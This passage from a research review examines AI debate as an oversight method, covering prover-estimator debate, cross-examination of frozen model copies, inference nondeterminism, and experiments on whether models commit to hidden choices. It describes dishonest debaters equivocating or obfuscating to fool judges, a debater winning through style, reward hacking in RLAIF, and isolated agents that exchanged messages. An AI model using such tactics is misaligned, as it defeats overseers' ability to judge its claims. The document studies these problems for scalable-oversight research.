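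The fixed number of human judgements can also be large. With the paper's constants, which were not optimised to be small, K = 1 requires about 20 million samples for the disputed step. The protocol also relies on debaters that predict human judgements accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether approximate predictions would be enough.

### Letting the challenger be unsure

If a debater has to write everything down, the two sides can no longer go straight to the point in dispute, which is the main attraction of debate. A debater who had written a large piece of software, for example, would need to document in advance why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep the ability to focus on the disputed point without requiring B to find the flaw.

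A breaks its claim into subclaims, and B only has to say how likely each one is to be true. A then chooses a subclaim to continue with and says whether B's probability is too high or too low. If A is right, it earns points in proportion to B's error. In the early rounds, the protocol measures that error by comparing B's probability for a claim with the probability implied by B's own figures for that claim's subclaims. In the last round, it compares B's probability with a human judgement.

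Suppose A splits a false claim into ten subclaims, nine true and one false, and nobody knows which is false. B gives each one a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim A picks is probably true, so B is off by only 10 percentage points. If A splits that subclaim in the same way, B's error falls to about 1 point. A can earn a large reward only by knowing where the false subclaim is, so B now has the advantage when neither side knows.

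The same caution can also defeat an honest A. If an argument needs all ten of its subclaims, and B gives each a 90% chance, the conclusion gets only a 35% chance, even if every subclaim is true. The protocol therefore works for an honest A only if the argument is *stable*. In the main theorem, this means that changing the probability of every subclaim by less than ε changes the probability of the conclusion by less than ε/2.

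An argument can be stable if it has more evidence than it needs. Suppose A has three independent pieces of evidence, any two of which would be enough. If B gives each piece a 90% chance of being correct, the conclusion has a 97.2% chance. B's error of 10 points on each piece becomes an error of less than 3 points on the conclusion, so errors shrink as the argument goes on instead of accumulating.

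An honest A must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly. If A can't, or if the argument isn't stable, A may lose while telling the truth, but an honest B can still beat a dishonest A. If A makes an argument stable by adding evidence, the judge has to know that the pieces are independent, meaning that they don't share a common error. The protocol can't check this, and being wrong about it is more dangerous than the other two failures.

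Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that B needs only somewhat more computing power than A, but their bound on B's size grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round. If ε is 0.1 and the full argument has a length of about n², the theorem requires over 10,000 subclaims per round, leaving out unspecified constants, and the bound then includes a factor of more than 2^20,000. B may need far less, but the bound amounts to "somewhat more" only in the complexity theorist's sense that this factor doesn't grow with n.

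The proof also shows only that a good B exists. The procedure that constructs B needs the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. The construction starts from a fixed A, so B again has to respond to A's strategy, as in the NEXP proof. The result holds on average over many questions, with no guarantee for any particular one.

### Holding A to a table that nobody writes out

Prover-estimator debate applies only to problems where both "yes" and "no" answers have proofs that can be checked in polynomial time with access to human judgement, so it does not reach NEXP either. But it uses something very close to a frozen copy. In the last round, the protocol runs A with no other debate context to get only the few bits of the proof that the judge needs. A never has to write out the rest. For an input of n = 1,000 bits and a proof of length n³, the full proof would be a billion bits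 long.

A frozen copy can commit A to a large object that has a compact description, and the judge can inspect any part of the object without reading the whole. At realistic sizes, this is probably the most useful part of cross-examination. Whether it exposes a lie depends on what B can work out from the description.

The impossible claim about labels shows the difference. Suppose A claims that 2²⁵⁶ + 1 items, numbered from 0, have distinct 256-bit labels. If A labels each item with the last 256 bits of its number, B can see immediately that the first and last items share a label. The judge then asks one copy about each item and reads 512 bits. If A instead computes the labels with a good cryptographic hash function, a short program designed to make matching outputs hard to find, two labels must still match. B can read the entire program, but the best known general method needs about 2¹²⁸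 tries to find a match.

A protocol for real debaters would have to let B use frozen copies when it can find a flaw and give probabilities when it can't. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of its research agenda, lists as an open problem whether prover-estimator debate can bring back counterarguments and cross-examination without bringing back obfuscated arguments. It also asks whether techniques from the multi-prover proofs could help.

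## Measurements of whether a model copy answers as a fixed function

The proofs assume that a copy's answers are repeatable and don't depend on harmless changes in wording or on what B has asked other copies. They also assume that all answers about one object describe the same object. Engineers can make answers repeatable and keep copies apart, and a fixed question format removes most effects of wording. Whether the answers describe the same object depends on the model and on how much of its earlier work the freeze preserves.

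### Sending the same request twice

The *temperature* setting controls how randomly a model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word). At temperature zero it always chooses the most likely token, so the same input should always produce the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which the open-weight model Qwen3-235B received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The runs produced 80 different texts, each 1,000 tokens long. The most common text appeared only 78 times, so two runs picked at random matched in full less than 8% of the time. But all 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New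 York City".

The differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1230 + 4 rounds to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1230 + 8 rounds to 1240. A language model computes very long sums, which a graphics chip splits among its cores. Servers process requests in batches, and the chip may split the sums differently when the batch size changes.

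Thinking Machines Lab found that the unpredictable order in which cores finish, which many engineers had blamed for the variation, plays no part when a model generates text. If a server received exactly the same batch again, it would return the same results. The variation looks random to users because they can't see how busy the server is.

The lab rewrote the three operations that contain such sums so that they always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts then came out identical. In a speed test on the smaller Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26.

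LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, adopted the method. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts SGLang's slowdown at about 34%. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured a larger slowdown in *LLM-42*. When one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, the server had to use the slower arithmetic for all 11, and its total output fell from 931 to about 415 tokens per second. Their system generates text the fast way, rechecks it in blocks with a fixed order of addition, and goes back to the last matching token if it finds a difference. More than half of requests never have to go back. *CoRun* (2026) instead controls the shape of each batch, and reports 15% to 324% more output than the batch-independent method on three large models. People who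 run a model on their own machines can therefore have repeatable copies with a moderate slowdown.

Even the uncorrected noise may be small in cross-examination, because the answers are short. Under the rules of Barnes and colleagues, a copy answers in at most 200 characters, or about 50 tokens, and the Feynman texts agreed for twice that length. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time and then again in batches. In most of the cases they show, the two versions matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they usually diverged almost at once.

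A copy is less likely to repeat a short answer when two replies are nearly equally likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this kind of noise matters for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 but has little effect on those near 0 or 1, so a copy that gives one answer a probability near 1 will repeat it.

Models that reason in writing before they answer are also more likely to diverge between runs. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, tiny rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of reasoning and change the final answer's accuracy. A copy that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before a 50-token answer can diverge at any of 5,050 tokens.

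Reusing stored calculations can also add noise to the answers of frozen copies. The copies all start from the same transcript, so a server can save time by storing its calculations for that transcript and reusing them. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studies how this reuse can change an answer even when the server handles one request at a time, because it changes how many tokens the chip processes together. The first copy that B questions might then answer differently from later ones for reasons unrelated to the question. To be repeatable, a system has to add numbers in the same order whether it reuses stored calculations or does them afresh.

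Users of commercial models have much less control. Some services accept a *seed*, a number that fixes the random choice of tokens, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed doesn't remove the rounding differences. Fewer models now let users set the temperature. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports that two GPT-6 models, as well as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rejected the setting, while Gemini accepted a temperature but ignored it. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) sent the same request 200 times to each of six commercial models at their default settings, which it recorded as unknown because the services don't disclose them.

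In a debate between commercial models, B and the judge would therefore have to treat each copy as an independent sample. B would have to estimate A's probabilities by asking repeatedly, and the judge would have to count failures over many checks.

### Keeping the copies apart

If a copy's answer depends on the size of the batch, it depends on the other copies, but only very slightly. Gond and colleagues explain that the result for a token changes with the order in which the chip adds up that token's own numbers, not with the contents of the other requests. A copy's answer might therefore shift with the number of other copies B is questioning at that moment, but not with what B is asking them.

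Isolation can also fail on a larger scale. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages. A frozen copy needs less freedom than an agent, since it only has to read one text and return another. The people running a debate can block all other access, but they have to check that they have done so, because the proofs don't cover copies that can communicate with one another.

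### Changing the wording

The NEXP proof requires a model copy to give the same answer about an item however the surrounding text is worded, but repeatable arithmetic guarantees the same answer only when the entire text is identical.

*Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) tests a related kind of dependence. It asked six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, to find errors in text at temperature zero. The framing of the request, including numbers mentioned in it, distorted how many errors the models reported. The study ran each version of a request once, so a single changed answer could be rounding noise, but that is a poor explanation for a systematic shift over thousands of cases.

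To tell the two causes apart in a single case, a researcher has to repeat each wording as well as vary it. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) does both. It puts 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu to each model 30 times in their original form and 30 times in each of five rewordings, for a total of 5,400 answers. The spread within one wording shows how much the answers vary when the question is unchanged, and any extra spread between wordings is due to the rewording.

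B needs the same comparison when it accuses A of inconsistency. If a copy says "yes" to one wording and "no" to another, B should put both wordings to several copies. The judge can't tell from two answers alone whether the wording made the difference or the answers would have varied even with the same wording.

A fixed question form, where only the item's number changes, avoids most of this. The form may still bias all of A's answers in one direction. In the game for Succinct 3-SAT, that bias doesn't help a dishonest A, because its table violates some clause anyway. But it can hurt an honest A by making its correct solution come out wrong, so A should have a chance to test the form before the debate begins.

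### A choice that nobody wrote down

So far, each question has had an answer the copy could work out from the text. The copies have a harder time agreeing on something A has supposedly chosen but never written down.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a game of twenty questions in which a person asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, asks yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers, but if the person regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits. There was no object at the start, because the model worked out each reply from the conversation so far, which didn't record one.

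Regenerating the reveal is equivalent to asking two frozen copies the same question. The physicist John Wheeler described a party version of Twenty Questions in which nobody picks an object and the answers gradually create one. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) uses this version as a comparison in a web application that teaches students how chatbots work.

An ordinary game of twenty questions doesn't test whether the model has committed to a secret word. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), the model must pick a secret word from a list, and it loses as soon as it contradicts itself. But a model that never picked a word can win by checking each new answer against its earlier ones, just as a dishonest A with a good memory can keep giving unused labels. A test of commitment has to use separate copies that can't see each other's answers.

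Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested this on 17 models. They told each model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it. They then asked in separate conversations whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, with 200 trials for each. If a model picks one number and answers honestly, its rates of "yes" for the ten numbers must add up to 1.

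For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05, meaning they said "no" to almost every question. Huang and colleagues conclude that these models hadn't committed to a number, which seems right. But a copy that always says "no" still has a fixed table, although the table doesn't describe any number from 1 to 10. B can show this by asking all ten questions or, with a larger range, by asking for the number itself.

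A total near 1 doesn't prove commitment to one number either. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085 because it answered "yes" to 7 in 60.5% of trials, to 6 in 20%, to 8 in 12.5%, and occasionally to other numbers. If ten separate copies with these rates were each asked about a different number, exactly one would answer "yes" only about 49% of the time, and otherwise either none or several would.

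The results also depended heavily on the range and the model version. The same GPT-4o had a total of 2.18 with a range of 1 to 3, and 0.08 with a range of 1 to 20. The May and November 2024 versions both scored 0 with a range of 1 to 10. A debate therefore has to use one exact version of the model from the freeze onward, because a different version has a different table of answers.

Lowering the temperature to 0.1 helped. GPT-4o then said "yes" to 7 in 89.5% of trials, and by the same calculation, ten copies would agree on a single number about 82% of the time. They would need no hidden memory to agree, since each copy arrives at 7 from the same text. This is closer to what cross-examination needs than a secret choice, because B can also work out that the answer is 7 but could only guess at a number picked with a hidden seed.

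An honest A is more likely to fail checks when several answers are equally good. Suppose a formula requires only that *x* and *y* differ, so that either one can be true if the other is false. If each copy picks one of these two solutions at random, the copies asked for *x* and *y* give the same value half the time. The formula has two clauses, "*x* or *y*" and "(not *x*) or (not *y*)", and each fails in a quarter of checks. An honest A that hasn't settled on a solution can therefore fail more often than a liar, who in the example with eight clauses could hold the failure rate down to an eighth by tossing coins.

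The remedy is for A to settle the choice in the transcript before the freeze. Here A could write "*x* is true". If the formula were too large to solve in writing, A would have to state a rule that picks out one solution.

### Freezing the notes as well

Shanahan and colleagues mention in a footnote that a chatbot could easily overcome the problem by recording its object in a hidden monologue, or in coded form in the visible conversation. Researchers have since tried the hidden monologue.

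Huang and colleagues asked models to do a magic trick in which they think of four numbers, rearrange and discard them as instructed, and then name two that should be equal. Most models that answered without written reasoning succeeded in fewer than 6% of 150 trials, and the best succeeded in 26%. Models that reason at length in writing can write the numbers down and look them up later. Among these, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in every trial and o3-mini in 97%, but o4-mini succeeded in only 36%.

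*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing frozen copies directly. In hangman, the model picks a secret word and the player guesses letters. After four turns, the researchers split the conversation into branches. In one branch they ask the model to reveal its word, and in each of the others they ask whether the word is a particular candidate. All five candidates, including the revealed word, fit the letters shown so far. To pass, the model must confirm the word it revealed and reject the other four. A second task works the same way, except that the model plays a patient with a secret illness.

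Every branch starts from the same conversation and gets one question, so it is a frozen copy in all but name. The main difference between conditions is what the freeze keeps. Baldelli and colleagues ran 50 games for each model and condition, at a temperature of 0.3, and counted the percentage that passed:

| Task and what the copy keeps | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
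| Hangman, conversation only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Hangman, with all private reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Hangman, with a short private note | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| Illness, conversation only | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Illness, with all private reasoning | 66 | 54 | 16 | 82 |
| Illness, with a short private note | 70 | 96 | 18 | 56 |

(The short note is the version that a fixed program tells the model to rewrite in full at every turn.)

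In hangman, a model that writes down its secret word mostly sticks to it, as long as the notes are frozen along with the conversation. Standard chat services discard the model's private reasoning after each turn, so the model may choose a word and then lose it. Baldelli and colleagues found this failure in ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Four existing memory systems, which search records of the conversation, passed 0% to 14% of hangman games.

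The results for the illness task are less clear. Qwen3 32B scored below 20% even with notes. Without notes, it often revealed its illness during the conversation, which the test counts as a failure because the illness is meant to stay secret. If it did the same with notes, its low score is weak evidence about its consistency. In a debate, A does no harm by stating its choice openly, and doing so would help B.

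Models without notes also failed in different ways. GPT-OSS 20B usually denied every candidate, including the one it revealed in another branch. GPT-OSS 120B did the same in the illness task, but in hangman it often confirmed several words. B could cite either kind of answer as a contradiction, even though neither model had anything to hide.

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that no model can play such games from the conversation alone. Suppose two words still fit, and the next guess is a letter that only one of them contains. The conversation is the same whichever word is the secret, so the model must answer with the same probabilities in both cases, and those probabilities can't be right for both words.

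The argument assumes that either word might be the secret, which leaves a gap that matters for debate. A model that always chose "jazz" after this particular opening could answer every guess correctly without any notes, and the player still wouldn't know the word. The proof rules out only a secret that varies from game to game while the text stays the same. A committed oracle doesn't need such a secret, because a table of answers determined entirely by the transcript is enough.

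These measurements favour freezing A's private notes and showing them to B, rather than deleting them, as the remedy for a hidden seed. Deleting the notes may also delete the only record of an honest A's choice, which freezing preserves. B could read them quickly, because the short notes usually stayed under 100 tokens, about a tenth of the length of the full reasoning.

Even with notes, the copies aren't perfectly reliable. If the five answers in a hangman game go wrong independently, a pass rate of 82% means about 4% of answers are wrong, and 98% means about 0.4%. An honest A with a 4% error rate could expect up to 8 failures in 200 checks, which is close to a limit of ten, so the judge would need to allow more failures or run more checks. With only 50 games, an observed pass rate of 82% is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 69% to 90%.

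A secret word is also much easier to keep fixed than a solution to a huge formula. The copy can read the word from its notes, but for the formula it would have to apply a written rule to whichever variable the judge named, and get the same result each time that variable came up. Another game run by Huang and colleagues suggests how hard this might be. GPT-4o had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects on size, weight and so on. It avoided contradictions in 13.5% of 200 games. When the researchers named the object for it at every step and supplied the correct rankings, it still avoided contradictions in only 27.5%.

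Huang and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that the main difficulty is remembering an unstated object. But GPT-4o still contradicted itself in nearly three quarters of the games, even with its choice written down. An error rate of about 0.5% per question would be enough to produce this result. Newer models may well make fewer errors than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but writing down the choice doesn't guarantee that every copy will apply it correctly.

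## Trials in which people or models were cross-examined

Barnes and colleagues came up with cross-examination while watching people argue about physics. In the second half of 2019, they ran debates at OpenAI in which people stood in for highly capable models. Two debaters who understood a problem well argued in front of a judge who didn't. One defended the right answer and had to be honest, while the other defended a clearly worse answer and was allowed to mislead. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

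The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The team looked for problems that attentive judges often got wrong but debaters could be sure about. A question about slinkies was unsuitable because videos showed what a slinky does, but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation of why.

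At first, the debaters took turns making statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and compare their accuracy with two baselines, judges' accuracy before reading anything and their accuracy after reading a single explanation of either the correct or the incorrect answer. The team dropped this plan, partly because the workers rushed. Even when very capable judges spent about an hour on the debates, though, they didn't work reliably. From then on, team members mostly tested the rules on each other and changed them whenever they found a problem. This was faster, but it left no baseline for judging whether a later rule helped.

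By the end of the year, each debater supported a position with two to four short claims and objected to the other's claims. If they disagreed about an objection, it became the subject of the next round, and the judge decided the debate based on the last round. The team told judges that exactly one debater was honest, so one proven lie was enough to settle a debate. These rules made it harder to change the subject, but they made ambiguity a bigger problem, because each new round left out some of the text that had made a phrase clear.

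### The iceberg with two displacements

In one debate, the dishonest side argued about an iceberg with an air bubble in it, floating in a tub of water. It claimed that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows.

Some made-up numbers show the trick. Suppose the iceberg has 1,000 litres of ice, weighing about 920 kilograms, and a 100-litre air bubble below the waterline. A floating object displaces its own weight in water, which here is 920 litres, since the air weighs almost nothing. At first, 820 litres of ice and 100 litres of air displace that water. After the air escapes and water fills the hole, the ice sinks until 920 litres of it are under water. The ice displaces 100 litres more than before, but the total is still 920 litres, so nothing spills.

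If B attacks the claim that the displacement increases, A can say it meant the ice alone. If B attacks the step from a greater displacement to spilled water, A can say it meant the ice and air together. B can try to explain the switch to the judge, but Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably in so few characters.

With the frozen-copy rule, B first asks a copy of A whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline, or only of ice. The question mentions both meanings, so it doesn't reveal which claim B will attack. B then chooses its attack according to the answer:

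- If the copy says "only ice", B attacks the conclusion, because water spills only if the total displacement increases.
- If the copy says "ice and air", B attacks the claim about sinking, because the air escapes instead of sinking lower.
- If the copy rejects both meanings, B rephrases the question, and can show the judge the evasive answers if the copy keeps refusing.

The phrase has other meanings too. "Weight" can mean mass times gravity or the net downward force, and the two differ slightly because the surrounding air also helps hold the iceberg up. Each question settles only one ambiguity, so B must anticipate every meaning that A might switch to. Barnes and colleagues hoped the rule would also handle ambiguities that one question can't resolve, but their worked example doesn't test this.

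### Substitutes for freezing a person

The team's two substitutes for freezing a human debater are meant to give people the same incentives.

In *good-faith backtracking*, the debaters go back when an answer surprises B, so that B can choose a different attack. For example, B might expect A to mean "ice and air", attack the claim that the displacement increases, and then hear that A meant only the ice. After they went back, A would have to stick to "only ice", and B would attack the conclusion instead. In their 2020 update, Barnes and Christiano add that debaters should tell each other as much as possible in advance about how they intend to answer.

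Backtracking only works if both sides cooperate, because a debater who was losing could keep sending the debate back. Barnes and colleagues thought this was acceptable for a substitute, since real frozen copies wouldn't depend on cooperation. But debates with backtracking therefore can't show how well the rule would work against someone determined to abuse it.

The other substitute uses teams of two. Debaters A and B each have a partner, who leaves the room before the debate starts. A and B write notes, hidden from the judge, about what they mean. If B suspects that A has adjusted an answer to suit the later debate, B can challenge it. A's partner then comes back, reads the debate and notes only up to the text that the question was about, and answers the same question. B's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from A's partner. If B's partner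 guesses right, B's team wins the debate.

Suppose A would have said "ice and air" 80% of the time when it made the claim, but always says "only ice" under attack. A's partner then gives a different answer from A 80% of the time, and B's partner can tell which is which. The other 20% of the time, the answers match and B's partner has to guess, so B wins 90% of these challenges overall. If A's answer doesn't depend on the later debate, B's partner can only guess and is right half the time.

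A 50% chance of success is far too high for a baseless challenge. One commenter pointed out that even if a wrong guess lost the debate, a dishonest team should challenge as soon as its chance of persuading the judge fell below 50%. Barnes and colleagues don't give the penalty for a wrong guess. If there were none, a team that made five baseless challenges would have about a 97% chance of winning at least one. Another commenter called this a fatal flaw and wanted a baseless challenge to have almost no chance of winning.

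Language models make this easy to fix because they can supply many partners. The people running the debate could take 20 answers from copies that have seen the whole debate and 20 from copies that haven't, pair them up, and require at least 16 correct guesses. A baseless challenge would then succeed about 0.6% of the time, and a challenge to the A in the example would succeed about 96% of the time.

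A challenge can also leak information. B's partner reads the whole debate, but A's partner doesn't. A debater who has given two conflicting answers could therefore challenge the other side just to tell its own partner which answer to support. If the rules allowed only one challenge per debate, a dishonest team could use it early so that the honest team couldn't.

A's partner might also guess how the debate went and give the answer A needs. For instance, if B always attacks the conclusion about the iceberg, A's partner can safely say "ice and air". B can make guessing harder by varying its attacks. Guessing is less of a threat with real frozen copies, because B can hear their answer before choosing an attack.

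The objection that a team could always answer "yes" applies to a commenter's yes-or-no variant, not to the rule that Barnes and colleagues published. Even in the variant, B could exploit this by asking, "Does the iceberg's displacement leave out the air?", since a "yes" commits A to one meaning. The published version has a different advantage: a person can recognise that "dog" and "canine" are the same answer, while a literal comparison would count them as a contradiction.

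### What the physics trials found

Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination "seems to help in practice" and looked promising in several examples. They gave no success rate for debates with or without it, and didn't say whether judges reached the 90% target. They would have needed about 96 correct judgements out of 100 to be reasonably confident that the true rate was above 90%. They also said they hadn't tested the teams of two.

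The December 2020 update presents cross-examination as the solution to ambiguity and describes both human substitutes again, but it still gives no success rate and no results for teams. The team had also changed many other rules by then. Debaters could give up part of their score to choose which point to argue next, and could dispute whether a set of true claims was misleading as a whole. They could also ask a neutral person what the physics question meant. Judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning screening questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. Even if judges did better after these changes, it would be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from cross-examination.

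In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Barnes said that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for the team's work, which she described as fiddling around with people who pretended to be models. She was most pleased with the cross-examination rule, but she defended it by explaining why it should work and didn't cite any win rates.

Barnes had originally wanted debaters to write down, before the debate began, every claim they might need, but this was impractical because an opponent could steer the debate in too many directions. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, suggested instead questioning a version of the debater that lacked the later knowledge.

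The rule probably wouldn't help in one of the physics debates, which was about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes played both sides. She was confident that, without friction, the water must squirt equally far from both pipes, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual-motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. Barnes couldn't find the mistake in this argument. B already knew everything that A knew, because she was playing both, so frozen copies don't help against an obfuscated argument like this one.

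### Questioning a model that remembers

In the best-known experiment on cross-examination between language models, *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), one model questioned another about a factual claim, then decided whether the claim was true. The examiner could ask follow-up questions for up to five turns. The model that answered was not frozen. There was no separate judge, and the same model could play both roles with different instructions.

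In one example, a model claims that Hera is the Greek god of marriage. The examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, and the model answers that it is Hymenaeus and that Hera is the *goddess* of marriage. After a follow-up question about Hymenaeus, the examiner rejects the claim.

Cohen and colleagues tested models including ChatGPT, GPT-3 and LLaMA on four sets of questions, mostly trivia and simple facts. Across these tests, the examiner caught over 70% of false claims, and over 80% of the claims it rejected were false. With ChatGPT in both roles, asking the model whether it was sure caught only 18% to 36% of false claims.

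Cross-examination can wrongly reject only a small share of true claims. On one question set, 80.9% of ChatGPT's claims were true, so 1,000 claims would include 191 false ones. An examiner that caught 70% of these with 80% precision would reject about 134 false claims and 33 true ones, or about 4% of the true claims.

But the examined model could see its earlier answers. It often contradicted itself anyway, probably because it had simply made a mistake and, unlike a dishonest debater, had no reason to defend the claim. The experiment therefore shows that questions can expose honest mistakes, but it provides little evidence about whether freezing helps to expose lies.

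The hangman test by Baldelli and colleagues did, in effect, use frozen copies, but it had no opponent looking for contradictions and no judge to persuade.

### Debates between models

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes cross-examination in its account of debate, but the early experiments it describes used QuALITY, a reading test. The debaters can see a passage, while the judge can see only short, verified quotations from it. The paper adds that when debaters have no such information advantage, debate does not do significantly better than asking the weak judge directly.

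Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an experiment with Claude 2 in which nobody asked the debaters questions. Earlier attempts had struggled because the models didn't engage with each other's arguments, so the researchers had each debater write a single argument without seeing the other's. They trained the judge along with the debaters, and its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw only the question and the two possible answers got about 67% right.

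The improvement during training is about 23 more correct answers out of 500. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) cites this work as an attempt that failed to raise judge accuracy significantly, and claims to be the first to succeed.

Before the Anthropic researchers also trained the judge, the debater learned to win through style. It opened its case for a wrong answer by saying that the right one might look correct "at first glance". Frozen copies wouldn't prevent this, because the phrase sways the judge without contradicting anything.

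More recent experiments use stronger models but compare debate with other methods. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared it with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. They found that debate did better when the judge was above a certain level of ability, for example with Claude Opus 4.6 as the debater and Opus 4.5 as the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, also from 2026, trained models on mathematics problems using rewards from a model judge. When a single model was trained this way, its rewards kept rising but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training through debate reduced this problem.

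These results suggest that having an opponent helps, but they are not evidence for or against letting the opponent question frozen copies.

*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, proposes borrowing cross-examination from American policy debate, a competition for school and university teams. In policy debate, an opponent questions the speaker for three minutes after each of the four opening speeches. The speaker remembers everything said so far, as in ordinary cross-examination. The post contains no experiment, and its author discovered the 2020 work by Barnes and colleagues only after publishing the post. Two debate researchers who replied were sceptical and thought human competitions could teach the field more about how debates fail than about how to make them work.

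The proposal identifies a problem that frozen copies could make worse. In one recent training project, critics learned to save their strongest objection for the final turn, when nobody could answer it. Policy debate deals with this by banning new arguments in the closing speeches. With frozen copies, B could likewise save a damaging quotation for the end, when an honest A could no longer explain it. The rules should therefore require B to show its quotations while A can still reply.

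### The missing comparison

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether frozen copies make debates more accurate. Such a test would run debates on the same questions under three sets of rules:

- **No questions:** B can only argue.
- **Questions with memory:** B can also question A, who remembers the whole debate.
- **Questions to frozen copies:** B can ask the same number of questions, but each goes to a separate copy of A that has seen nothing since the claim in dispute.

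Comparing the second and third conditions would isolate the effect of freezing if the judge reads about the same amount of text in both. A should defend the right answer in half the debates, because frozen copies could also make an honest A look inconsistent. The results should include both how often an honest A loses and how often a dishonest A wins, since a single accuracy figure could hide an increase in one of these errors.

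The debaters would need training under each set of rules, with a reward for winning. Otherwise a dishonest A might contradict itself even when it remembers its answers, as the models in *LM vs LM* did, and freezing would seem to add nothing. The questions should also depend on concepts that are hard to pin down, like the iceberg's displacement, because A has little room to change what it means when answering trivia questions. The problems should be new, since a model may well have read *Thinking Physics*.

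At least some of the judges should be people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports in its title a difference between human and model judges, so a result with model judges might not carry over to people.

If freezing raised the share of correct judgements from 75% to 85%, the experiment would need only about 250 debates in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. At ten minutes per debate, all three conditions would take human judges about 125 hours.

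Researchers could first run a smaller test that repeats *LM vs LM* but sends each question to a fresh copy shown only the original claim. To make the examined model more like a dishonest debater, they could tell it to defend the claim whether or not it is true. The lies could come from the set of plausible false claims that Cohen and colleagues built by asking models for wrong answers. If questioning fresh copies exposed more of these lies than questioning a model with memory, without also making many more true claims look false, the full debate experiment would be worth running.
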